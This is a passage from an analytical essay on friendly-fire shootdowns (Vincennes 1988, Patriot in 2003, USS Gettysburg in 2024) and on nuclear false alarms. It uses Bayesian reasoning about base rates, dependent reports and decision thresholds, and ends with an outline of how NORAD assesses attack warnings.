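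The main objection to giving operators more control is that it takes time. A ballistic missile moving at 3,000 miles an hour travels about 8 miles during a 10-second check. If many missiles arrive together, operators may not be able to approve each engagement before some of them hit. Hawley accepts this objection and supports a high level of automation against such attacks. He also warns that operators who trust a system too little may not let it act quickly enough.

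One compromise would be to let Patriot fire automatically at ballistic missiles but require approval for everything else. This would keep the speed where crews need it most, and it might protect aircraft that the computer mislabels as anti-radiation missiles. It would not have protected the F/A-18, which Patriot engaged as a ballistic missile. Any rule that depends on the computer's classification fails when the classification is wrong. Commanders could instead allow automatic fire only when they expect a missile attack and have kept friendly aircraft out of the area, though this would restrict air operations.

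Giving operators more control will also achieve little if they do not know how to use it. After the war, the Army began teaching them to question the computer's classifications and included incidents like those of 2003 in their training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that operators still changed jobs before they were fully proficient. He estimates that it takes several years of full-time work just to become competent. His team had demonstrated a course built around repeated practice on difficult cases, with good results. The Army let units buy the training equipment but changed little about how it taught operators.

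## Why other observers did not correct the error

Better-trained operators would have made these errors less likely, but other people were also in a position to notice them, and none of them prevented the shootdowns. In 1988 another US ship was tracking Flight 655. In 2003 the crew of a radar plane had identified the F/A-18s over Iraq as friendly. In December 2024 a staff officer in an aircraft carrier's strike group saw friendly symbols on a track that the cruiser USS Gettysburg was engaging as a missile.

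To correct a crew's mistake, an outside observer needs data that did not come from that crew, a working channel to reach them, and enough time. The crew must also expect objections from the observer and be willing to act on them. If any of these is missing, having an observer can be worse than having none, because the crew may take the observer's silence for agreement.

### When two reports count as one

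Two reports are independent if a mistake in one does not make the same mistake in the other more likely. Reports are often not independent because one person has heard the other. A practical test for this is to ask whether the second person would have reported the same thing if the first had stayed silent. Two people who never speak can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same faulty instrument, so their reports are not independent either.

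Reports that depend on each other are still evidence, but they add less than they seem to. Designers of nuclear warning systems try to avoid this dependence by using two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles.

Crowe doubted that the reports by Vincennes crew members of a descending aircraft were independent, and Fogarty's timeline gives some support for that doubt. The operator who sent the warnings on the military distress frequency remembered saying on an internal circuit that the contact was losing altitude, and hearing the coordinator and the identification supervisor say so too. The operator did not give a track number, which made the report harder to check. Another crew member did not recall hearing any such report on that circuit, so we don't know how far it spread.

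### A frigate and an admiral in 1988

The frigate USS Sides was the best-placed observer, as it was following the airliner with its own radar and IFF equipment. USS Elmer Montgomery, the other US ship in the gun battle, never found the airliner on radar. An AWACS radar plane was in the air, but its radar could not cover the whole Gulf and it sent no data.

At about 0651Z, roughly three minutes before the launch, an operator on Sides read a civilian code from the aircraft and concluded it was a "HAJ" flight, the crews' nickname for this regular airliner. A second crew member remembered the same conclusion and said the two of them had told the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons and sensors for the captain. That officer did not remember hearing it. Another witness recalled growing excitement and yelling in the frigate's command center about a commercial aircraft.

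The captain of Sides decided that the aircraft was not a threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane in the west. Fogarty's published text, which has many deletions, contains no message to Vincennes about either decision.

The Sides operators' judgment that the aircraft was the regular airliner would have been more useful to Rogers than their captain's judgment that it was no threat to Sides. The captain had considered how close the aircraft would come to his own ship, how poorly suited an F-14 was to attacking ships, the absence of radar signals, and past experience. His judgment would not have answered Rogers's question, because the aircraft was only crossing in front of Sides but was flying straight at Vincennes. The operators' judgment would have challenged the F-14 label directly, and it would have come from people who had not seen the stray military code.

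At about 0651Z, a senior officer put the frigate Sides under Rogers's tactical control. To object, its officers would have had to contradict, in the middle of a battle, the captain who had just taken charge of them and whose ship had the more powerful radar. This can't have made it easier to object, though Fogarty does not say that it deterred anyone.

Part of what Sides knew reached Vincennes. An operator there was about to send a warning when another ship's challenge came over the radio, probably the one from Sides that included the airliner's transponder code. But Sides had addressed the message to the airliner, and the code was already in the computer on Vincennes. The Vincennes crew needed to hear what the crew of Sides thought the code meant.

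Rear Admiral Less had a working voice channel and the authority to stop the engagement, but without a data link he could not check Vincennes's report of an F-14. His staff had airline schedules, but they kept them in the operations office and had not plotted them in the room where he was following the battle. Someone who looked at the schedule might have asked whether the 0620Z flight to Dubai had left on time.

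Less's agreement therefore added no evidence about the aircraft, though his order to warn it first was useful. There is little sign that Rogers mistook Less's agreement for confirmation, since the published list of Rogers's reasons does not include it.

The reports sent after the shootdown also show how a label can become more definite without new data. At 0710Z Less's headquarters reported an "unknown assumed hostile". Vincennes reported at 0719Z that it had shot down an F-14, and at 0727Z the headquarters confirmed the kill of an Iranian F-14. A reader in Washington would have seen two commands agreeing, but the identification had come from one ship. By 1445Z the headquarters knew that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai and was calling the target a "probable" F-14. Almost two hours later, Vincennes's detailed report still called it an F-14.

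### Patriot batteries on their own

Unlike Less, the crew of the E-3 AWACS radar plane in Iraq had a separate view of the aircraft. They identified it as friendly, but that identification was never attached to Patriot's track. The Defense Science Board thought this was a general weakness. It wrote that the links and the ability to correlate tracks among Patriot, AWACS and Aegis were "simply not there", although people tended to assume that the three systems routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

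Some of the obstacles may have been rules rather than equipment. In March 2004 Larry Lewis of CNA briefed the board's task force about a ban on moving data in and out of the theater and about Defense Department regulations that limited track correlation. The public summary gives only the briefing's title, so we can't tell how much these rules contributed to the shootdowns.

Matching reports from two Patriot batteries had made the command center more confident, but they were a poor cross-check. The batteries used the same type of radar and classified tracks in the same way, so if one misclassified a jet as a missile, the other could easily do the same. Agreement between two radars in different places would normally be good evidence that some object was there, though not that it was a missile. If interference between radars had created the track, as Hawley's account suggests, the agreement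 might not have shown even that an object was there. The identification from the E-3 was more independent, but it did not affect the center's decision.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

By 2024 the US Navy had many more ways to share and check an aircraft's identity. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, Gettysburg was the most advanced cruiser of its class because it was the first to go through a deep modernization. It ran air defense for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier strike group, which was in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships with missiles and drones.

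The Navy released its 152-page investigation of the shootdown on 4 December 2025, but blacked out the names and many of the conclusions. Marine Corps Times gives the fullest account of the events.

Gettysburg's crew had good reason to expect missiles. *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* cites a US official who told TWZ that the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, with reports of more drones in the air. Rogers had been warned of a possible air attack, but Gettysburg's crew knew that missiles had flown toward their ships that night.

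The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg knew less about where friendly aircraft would be. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship had no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen. Members of its watch team did not understand when the strikes would happen or how the jets would return. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. A ten-day exercise meant to teach the ships to work together had shrunk to two days because the Navy was short of refueling ships.

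Several systems could still have shown the crew that the returning jets were friendly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the condition of those systems.

| Source | What it should have given the crew | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A friendly reply linked to each jet's track | Intermittent faults, including old replies on the display, missing Mode V replies and failures to correlate |
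| Link 16 data link | Each jet's report of its own position and identity | Degraded for weeks, with repeated outages |
| Ship's SPY-1 radar | A continuous track of each jet | Reduced coverage during a helicopter landing, until shortly before the launches |
| E-2D radar plane | A separate view from the air | Radar trouble |

The Aviationist also reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. That is hard to reconcile with these faults, which its article partly describes. The statement may mean only that the weapons worked as the crew directed.

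The IFF faults were especially dangerous because the people on watch did not know about them. When the ship's own equipment is failing, a missing reply is almost no evidence that a jet is hostile. According to Marine Corps Times, investigators found that the crew had a "false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. The Tornado's crew had also been unaware that their transponder had failed, but here the fault was in the ship's equipment.

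#### The sequence

Times are in Z and follow Marine Corps Times. It was already 22 December in the Red Sea.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1700Z | The strike group launches its planned strikes on Yemen |
| About 1800Z to just after 2100Z | Link 16 is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders give more jets the job of defending the ships |
| Shortly before 2325Z | The jets return while Gettysburg changes its watch and lands a helicopter; its crew tags two of them "unknown" |
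| 2325Z | Gettysburg fires at the first jet; the strike group's lawyer sees "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly aircraft, on a supposed missile |
| By 2326Z | Gettysburg fires at a second jet |
| Almost 2330Z | The strike group's battle watch captain has still given no order to stop firing |

The first jet was a Super Hornet that had been refueling other aircraft and was about to land on Truman. Its two aviators at first thought the cruiser was firing at a drone. When the missile turned toward them, they ejected, and both survived. The second crew had taken fuel from that jet shortly before and saw it explode. They accelerated, and the missile fired at them passed one or two plane lengths behind. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. The published accounts do not explain why, though this may have been the one case in which somebody caught the error.

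The aircraft got no warning, according to a helicopter commander quoted by Business Insider. Operators who believe they are tracking a cruise missile would not normally try to radio it. But the Super Hornets' crews had radios and were about to land on a ship in the same group, so even one challenge on the right frequency might have revealed the mistake.

#### What happened to the doubts

The captain of Gettysburg, Justin Hodges, was among those who had been uneasy. He told investigators that he was surprised when commanders gave the strike jets a new defensive task. He had called his superiors about it, but his concern was the plan, not the target. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had already landed. That would have made a careful officer more willing to fire on an unknown track.

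The lawyer made the observation at 2325Z, the same minute as the first launch, so it was probably too late to save the first jet. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread among the staff, but the battle watch captain, who was following events for the admiral, gave no order for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard. Both accounts can be true if the calls came from people who could not give Gettysburg orders, such as the aircrews.

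Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that at least one operator on Gettysburg had earlier received a valid Mode V reply from the jet. By his account, the ship then shut down part of its radar to protect the landing helicopter, and when the radar picked the jet up again, an operator identified it as a missile. Eyer wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources. If he is right, the ship lost the jet's identity along with its old track, much as the airliner's old number on Vincennes stopped referring to the airliner.

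Eyer says that another operator recognized the jet from its radar signals but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer also says that somebody on the carrier announced on the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough for anyone to act. Press accounts of the investigation do not confirm these stories, but the stories fit the investigation's finding that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

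The investigators blamed a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up about a colleague's mistake and persisting until someone corrects it. This is a fair criticism of the second shot. They found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped it, and that his staff had about a minute to do so. Under command by negation, which Rogers had also practiced, the staff's silence was in effect approval.

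The criticism is less convincing for the first shot. We don't know how long before 2325Z anybody outside the cruiser realized that it was about to fire on a friendly jet. The information may have been spread across the strike group, with no one person having enough of it to object.

The Navy also judged the two captains by different standards. Fogarty called Rogers's decision prudent given the information Rogers used. The 2025 report judged Hodges's decision against all the information available to him and found it "neither reasonable nor prudent". By that stricter standard, Rogers would have been judged more harshly than he was in 1988, because a console near him showed the correct altitude. The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025.

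### What the fixes since 1988 changed

By 2024, some of the information and equipment missing in the earlier cases was available. Unlike Less, at least one member of the Truman staff could see that a target was friendly. The strike group also had its own radar plane, an encrypted IFF mode that did not exist in 1988, and a data link that aircraft could use to identify themselves. With these tools, the crew had more chances to catch a mistake, but also more reason to assume that a track without a friendly label was hostile.

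The tools may also have been less independent than they looked. Eyer says that the jets' reports of their own positions, identifications based on radar signals, and Mode V replies sometimes got stuck in the same Aegis program. Although each comes from a different source, one software fault could keep all three from the crew. TWZ's account of the investigation partly supports this. It mentions defects in both IFF and the position reports, but not a common cause.

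A second cruiser might not have helped either. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem was not "just a cruiser issue" and affected ships "across the board". Another ship with the same fault could have shown the same jets as unknown, which would have looked like confirmation.

Fogarty's technical recommendations, which covered the IFF range gate and the altitude display, would not have repaired a link between IFF and the rest of the combat system. Crowe's advice about people was more relevant. It included having senior officers confirm important reports and improving discipline on voice circuits. According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion contributed to the Gettysburg shootdown.

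The Navy also shortened the training of both ships. Vincennes left for the Gulf early in 1988, so it missed the end of a fleet exercise and two exercises designed for ships going to the Middle East. It did some replacement training on the way, and Fogarty considered its preparation adequate. The Navy had certified both ships as ready, but some of the practice it cut might have exposed problems. A strike group official said of the two-day exercise in 2024 that they "never really got a chance to learn from the integration".

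One shootdown does not show that the newer systems made misidentification more common. More than 30 US warships took part in the fighting over about two years, and the Houthis tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times. As with Patriot, we would also need to know how many mistakes crews caught before firing. Some mistakes were harmless only by luck. In February 2024 a German warship fired on a US Reaper drone by mistake, and Business Insider reports that the missiles did not reach it because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

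Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis defects and has started 15 training initiatives. Officials said in December 2025 that the software work was still going on. Correcting the known faults should help, but new ones will probably appear, so crews also need to know when a check has stopped working. With a clear warning that IFF was unreliable, Gettysburg's new watch would have known not to count a missing reply against the jets. The officials did not say whether the repairs included such a warning.

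## How rare attacks and strong expectations make alarms misleading

Even an accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system wrongly flags one harmless object in 10,000. If it observes a million harmless objects and one real threat, it will flag about 100 harmless ones, and a crew that fires at everything it flags will be wrong about 99% of the time. The crew needs to know the base rate, which is the share of observed objects or events that are real threats.

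Bayes' rule combines the base rate with new evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that an object is a threat before new evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the object is a threat than if it is harmless. Odds of 1 to 10 mean one chance in 11, or about 9%.

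### The Patriot figures

Patriot crews in Iraq wrongly engaged friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 coalition sorties, or only once per 20,500. But because the crews engaged only nine missiles, those two errors made up 18% of their 11 engagements.

Bayes' rule connects the two figures. The prior odds that a given object was a threatening missile were 9 to 41,000. Crews engaged every such missile but only one friendly sortie in 20,500, so the likelihood ratio was 20,500. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 9 to 2 that an engagement was correct.

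If Patriot had engaged one missile instead of nine and made the same two errors, two of its three engagements would have been wrong. With 900 missiles, two of 902 engagements would have been wrong. The Defense Science Board made a similar point when it called Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for the war in Iraq. Automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

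This calculation treats every sortie as an equal chance to make a mistake, although some aircraft never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. The board estimated millions of possible observations, so the error rate per observation may have been far below 1 in 20,500. A jet with a broken transponder descending toward a battery was at much greater risk than average. Two errors are also too few to establish a rate. If errors occur at random, two would be reasonably consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 170,000 sorties to 1 in 5,700. None of this changes the share of engagements that were wrong, because that share is calculated from engagements rather than sorties.

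### Using an expectation once or twice

A crew should take its expectations into account. Rogers had a warning of a possible air attack on 3 July 1988, so he was right to consider an attack more likely than on an ordinary day. But it is a mistake to let that expectation also change how the crew reads the evidence.

Suppose a crew starts with odds of 1 to 10 that an approaching aircraft is an attacker. If an operator then reports something twice as likely from an attacker as from an airliner, the odds rise to 2 to 10, a probability of about 17%. If the crew expects an attack so strongly that the same report seems 20 times as likely from an attacker, the odds become 20 to 10, or about 67%. The crew has then counted its expectation twice, in the prior odds and again in the likelihood ratio, without learning anything more about the aircraft. Scenario fulfillment, the explanation Fogarty's medical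 advisers offered for the false reports of a descent, would have this effect.

Double counting is harder to notice when several people share the work. An operator who expects an attack may interpret an unclear reading as a sign of one and report "descending". The captain, who has the same expectation, then treats that word as new evidence. Operators can partly prevent this by reporting the readings themselves, such as two altitudes and the time of each, and leaving the captain to combine them with what he already believes.

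The same mistake can make people dismiss a real attack. Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000 before a warning arrives, and the warning is 5,000 times as likely during an attack as otherwise. The warning should raise the odds to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. An officer who assumes it must be another glitch, and so treats it as only 50 times as likely during an attack, will put the probability at about 5%.

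A low expectation of attack has still been useful in nuclear warning. Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis and knew their equipment was unreliable. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concludes that both beliefs helped them recognize false alarms. Low tension had a similar effect in the United States during a false alarm in 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. It was reasonable to rely on these expectations, because a surprise attack was unlikely and an alarm is weaker evidence when the equipment is known to be faulty.

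The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, once used a riskier procedure, in which the expectation of an attack could count as evidence of one. According to Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of the three could justify a "high-confidence" assessment of an attack (quoted in the *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's 2013 study of inadvertent nuclear war). In a crisis, intelligence might already count as one of the two, so a single false alarm from a satellite or radar could be enough to justify that assessment.

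Barrett and colleagues compare the intelligence estimate to a Bayesian prior. As a prior, it belongs in the calculation, but it should not have a fixed weight equal to that of a radar detection. A president who hears "high confidence" may assume that two sensors agree. He may also count the crisis twice, by adding what he already knows about it to an assessment that includes it.

Blair also reported that NORAD would treat an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a positive sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. An outage is some evidence of an attack if an enemy would probably disable sensors first. But sensors also fail for ordinary reasons, even during a crisis, and the more often they do, the weaker that evidence is.

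### Multiplying reports that are not independent

Independent reports can quickly strengthen a weak suspicion. If three officers each give an independent report that doubles the odds, together the reports multiply the odds by 8. Prior odds of 1 to 10 become 8 to 10, or a probability of about 44%. But if the second and third officers are only repeating the first, the three reports together only double the odds, and the probability is about 17%.

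Most real cases fall between these extremes. The second report's factor should be how much more likely that report is in an attack than without one, given that the first officer has already spoken. If that factor is only 1.2 and the third report's is 1.1, multiplying them by the first report's factor of 2 gives 2.64, and the probability of an attack is about 21%. On Vincennes, two officers called the aircraft an F-14 largely because of one IFF reading, so the second report's factor should have been close to 1.

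Sensors have the same problem. Turner's *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures* (1969) examined ways to combine several warning systems, using hypothetical detection and false-warning rates. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose two sensors each detect 95% of attacks and each gives a false alarm on one day in 100.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks detected | Days with a false alarm |
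|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 99.75% | About 2 in 100 |
| Both must agree, errors independent | 90.25% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both must agree, half of false alarms shared | About 90% | About 1 in 200 |

Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. If the sensors' errors are independent, an alarm from both has a likelihood ratio of about 9,000. If half of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, such as a fault in a shared computer, the ratio falls to about 180. An officer who did not know about the shared cause would overestimate the strength of the evidence by a factor of about 50.

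### Counts of nuclear warnings

The best public counts of nuclear warnings come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate inquiry into two false alerts in June 1980. It explains that satellites look for the heat of a missile's engine, but that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. The military has to make the system sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so it has to sort through many detections of harmless events.

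When something needs checking, duty officers at four command posts hold a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, more senior officers join a threat assessment conference. A missile attack conference would include the president. The table covers the 18 months from January 1979 to June 1980.

| Type of conference | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine missile display | 3,703 |
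| Missile display for a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 |

Three of the four threat assessments came from a falling rocket body, simulated data and a faulty computer chip. The other followed a real launch, but the Soviet Union had fired the four submarine missiles in a training exercise, so even a correct report of a launch does not establish that an attack is under way.

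These figures are often misunderstood. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article about the policy of launching on warning, repeats a claim by the Center for Defense Information, a research group, that US systems generated 20,784 "false indications of missile attacks" from 1977 through 1984. Most of these were probably not false alarms in any useful sense, because the number is probably a count of routine display conferences. The rate Hart and Goldwater reported would give about 19,700 such conferences in eight years. They dealt with events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and some took place only because the military was moving or reconfiguring a sensor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes display conferences as a normal response to foreign missile launches.

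A better measure is the number of display conferences about possible threats. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists the annual figures for 1977 through 1983, which range from 43 to 255 and total 999. Only six threat assessment conferences took place in those years. Even these counts leave out some errors. NORAD's spokesmen told the Senate inquiry that computers or communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. Evidence on the Soviet side is much scarcer. Podvig found almost no documents and had to rely mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

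The US counts show how much the chance that an alarm is real depends on the base rate of attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and that any real attack would lead to both kinds of conference. With about 143 possible-threat displays a year, the chance that any one of them was an attack would be about 1 in 143,000. With less than one threat assessment a year, the chance for each would be about 1 in 860. The officers' screening would have removed most of the harmless events, but an alarm that reached the second stage would still almost certainly be false.

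Now suppose a severe crisis in which the chance of an attack during one particular week is 1%. At the same false-alarm rate, the chance of a false threat assessment that week is about 1.6%, so a threat assessment would have about a 38% chance of being real. The increase is justified because an attack was already more likely before the alarm. Officers therefore cannot safely judge an alarm in a crisis by how many they have dismissed in peacetime.

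### How sure a decision-maker needs to be

A probability alone cannot settle whether to act. Let p be the probability that an attack is real, C_false the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_miss the cost of failing to act on a real attack. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, while waiting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is better when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

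A captain who counts only lives and expects a real attack to kill 60 of his crew should be more than 83% sure he is under attack before firing on a target that might instead be an airliner with 290 people on board. If the target might instead be a friendly jet with a crew of two, the threshold falls to about 3%. A captain who gives his own crew ten times the weight of strangers would fire on the possible airliner at 33%. Many people would reject that weighting, but a captain also has a duty to protect his ship, and the calculation doesn't determine how to balance that duty against the lives of strangers.

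A crew with a low threshold for firing still needs to consider base rates. A Patriot crew might reasonably fire at a suspected anti-radiation missile even if the chance that it is one is well below 50 percent, because such a missile could kill several of them. But if Iraq had no such missiles, as Postol's account implies, the probability was close to zero, which is below any sensible threshold for firing.

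The formula also assumes only two choices, but a captain can often turn away, send another warning or take 10 seconds to check an altitude. Waiting is worthwhile if the new information could change the decision and the delay barely weakens the ship's defense.

For nuclear decisions, the threshold depends on the action. During the June 1980 alerts, bomber crews started their engines so that they could escape if an attack was real. Hart and Goldwater called this prudent, because responding to a false alarm did little harm and a delay could have lost the aircraft. If losing the bombers would be 10,000 times as bad as a needless engine start, an attack probability of just over 1 in 10,000 is enough to justify starting the engines. A less obvious harm is that the other side may see the preparations and think an attack is more likely.

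Launching missiles is different because nobody can recall them. In a 1980 memo to President Carter, quoted by Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. If launching on a false alarm would be 1,000 times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, the president would need to be more than 99.9% sure the attack was real, far above the 38% in the crisis example.

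People dispute the ratio of 1,000 mainly because they disagree about C_miss. Launching in response does not stop the incoming missiles, so C_miss is only the additional harm from not launching immediately. People who support a quick launch can argue that this harm is large. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy much of the ground-based warning and command system, which might leave a president less able to respond later. An enemy who expected the United States to wait might also be more tempted to attack. That second argument is about the value of having a quick-launch policy, and a president could support such a policy beforehand but still have good reason not to carry it out.

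Critics think the additional harm from waiting is small compared with starting a nuclear war by mistake. Podvig reports that Soviet planners expected only about 15% of their mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. They therefore had less to lose by waiting for nuclear explosions before responding. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* adds the risk of a missile launching because of a malfunction. The warning could then be accurate, but a nuclear response could still be a terrible mistake.

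C_false is also uncertain. Barrett and colleagues write that a large US-Russian nuclear war could reduce food production for years and might lead to human extinction. Someone who gives that possibility much weight will set a threshold so close to certainty that no warning system could meet it before the missiles arrive. The critics have the stronger case about the consequences of a single decision, because a country with surviving submarines can still retaliate later but can't undo a mistaken launch.

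### What nobody can measure

Analysts can count a warning system's false alarms, but they can't measure how often it would miss a real nuclear attack, because it has never faced one. The miss rate is the number of missed attacks divided by the number of attacks, and both numbers are zero.

Bayes' rule also requires a likelihood ratio, which compares how often a warning appears in an attack with how often it appears without one, and history supplies only the second figure. Tests and foreign launches can show how well satellites and radars detect missiles, but not how the whole system would perform while an enemy was jamming sensors, destroying command posts and firing hundreds of missiles at once. Officers recognized the false data in June 1980, but Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of such data.

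No one can measure how often leaders would launch on a false warning. Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the probability by first treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusting for the cases in which leaders faced a serious false warning and did not launch. With n such cases and no launches, the average probability is 1/(n + 2). They had so few cases that their estimates mostly reflect the starting assumption. For periods of low tension they counted one case, a Norwegian research rocket that Russian radar detected in 1995, which gives a one-in-three chance of launching at the next serious false warning. For a crisis they had no cases, which gives a one-in-two chance.

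Podvig doubts that Russia's leaders used their nuclear command terminals during the 1995 event. If he is right and the case does not count, the estimate for low tension rises from one in three to one in two, even though there would have been one fewer close call. The model has a similarly odd result when false alarms are rarer. Each alarm is then more likely to reach the president, because officers have a shorter record of dismissing them.

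The model's average estimate is a 2% chance each year that the United States or Russia will launch on a false warning, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Decades without a nuclear war do little to narrow that range. The chance of 37 years without such a launch is about 47% at 2% a year and about 99% at 0.02%, so by Bayes' rule, those 37 years raise the odds of the lower figure relative to the higher one by a factor of only about 2.

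## How nuclear attack warnings are assessed

Attack assessment means judging whether a warning is real and, if so, how large the attack is and what its targets are. NORAD does this for attacks on North America. Hart and Goldwater described the process in 1980, and *JP 3-72* (2020), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual of US nuclear doctrine, outlines a later version. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which controls the country's long-range nuclear forces, gives more detail. Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a partly censored copy and explained it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026). He warns that newer rules may have replaced the instruction. The main steps are in the same order in all three documents, so the outline is probably still right even where the equipment has changed.

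### Detecting a launch

Infrared satellites would give the first sign of an attack. In 1980 the system compared each heat signature with signatures recorded from earlier Soviet launches. An algorithm can do this matching, but it has to pick out launches from a background that includes solar glare and the aurora. According to the 2011 instruction, the sensor system or its operator can then release a report to the command centers, and engineers can adjust the rate of false reports but never reduce it to zero.

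A satellite can follow a missile this way only while the engine burns, usually for a few minutes. One satellite measures the direction of the heat but not its distance. Two satellites in different places can locate the missile because their lines of sight cross there.

Ground radars then look for the missile itself. The United States has them in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, North Dakota, Greenland and Britain. Confirming a satellite warning by radar, which works on a different physical principle, is called dual phenomenology. Sunlight reflected from a cloud may look like a missile's exhaust to an infrared sensor, but it will not produce a radar echo that moves like a missile. Radars make different errors. In 1960 a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*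 (2012), a collection of declassified documents. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon misclassified a falling space object as a submarine-launched missile.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that satellites provide "indications of a missile launch" and that radars provide "confirmation of nuclear attack". The second phrase is too strong, because radar can confirm that objects are flying toward the United States but not whether they carry nuclear warheads. Separate sensors that detect nuclear explosions would confirm a nuclear attack, but only after the first warhead had exploded.

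Dual phenomenology also takes time. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes. The National Security Archive puts the warning from infrared satellites at 25 to 30 minutes and the warning from the northern radars at about 15. Officers might therefore have only satellite data for 10 to 15 minutes. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner, and a radar network built in the 1960s to detect such missiles gave only three to seven minutes' warning.

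Coverage can be incomplete too. Under the 2011 instruction, a type of sensor gets the best rating, "green", if it covers at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come. Even when satellites and radars are both green, an officer could be assessing a launch that only one of them can observe.

### Counting missiles and predicting where they will land

When several sensors report missiles, computers and officers have to work out which reports refer to the same missile, and this determines how large the attack appears. If two sensors each detect the same five missiles and the computer fails to match their reports, the display may show ten.

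Duplicate messages create a similar risk. According to Hayes, the US system sends each report over a fast link and again over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. Software at the receiving end has to recognize the slower copy and delete it. If it failed, one report might look like two launches, or like two reports that confirmed each other.

One such mistake is a "double release", the instruction's term for a station reporting a single missile under two different track numbers. The station must cancel one of the reports at once and tell users by voice which missile is real. Another mistake is "event mistyping", such as labeling a missile that threatens only forces in one region as an event for the strategic warning system. The rules on both mistakes apply to regional warning, which Strategic Command runs separately from the system for warning of an attack on North America.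 But the two systems share satellites and some ground stations, and a mistyped event could pass from one to the other.

The regional system also allows more false reports, because short-range missiles arrive so quickly that commanders there have chosen to get reports early. In peacetime an operator has to take two separate actions to release a report, which guards against releasing one by accident. In a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one action.

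The computer estimates a missile's launch point by tracing its path backward. The estimated impact point depends heavily on the missile's speed when its engine stops. By the standard equations of ballistic flight, a 1% error in that speed moves the estimated impact point by roughly 270 miles for a missile with a range of about 6,200 miles. Early estimates therefore cover a wide area, called a threat fan. One of the four missiles in the Soviet submarine exercise of March 1980 had a fan that appeared to reach the United States, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The sensors had detected a real missile and classified it correctly, but its possible impact area made it look like a threat.

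### From a track to the president

When sensors report a launch, NORAD's command director contacts the sensor sites while the Pentagon's command center opens a conference with the other command posts. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the director then quickly tells everyone on the line whether the launch threatens North America. NORAD also states how confident it is in the warning. A person makes this judgment, but it depends on tracks and estimates produced by computers.

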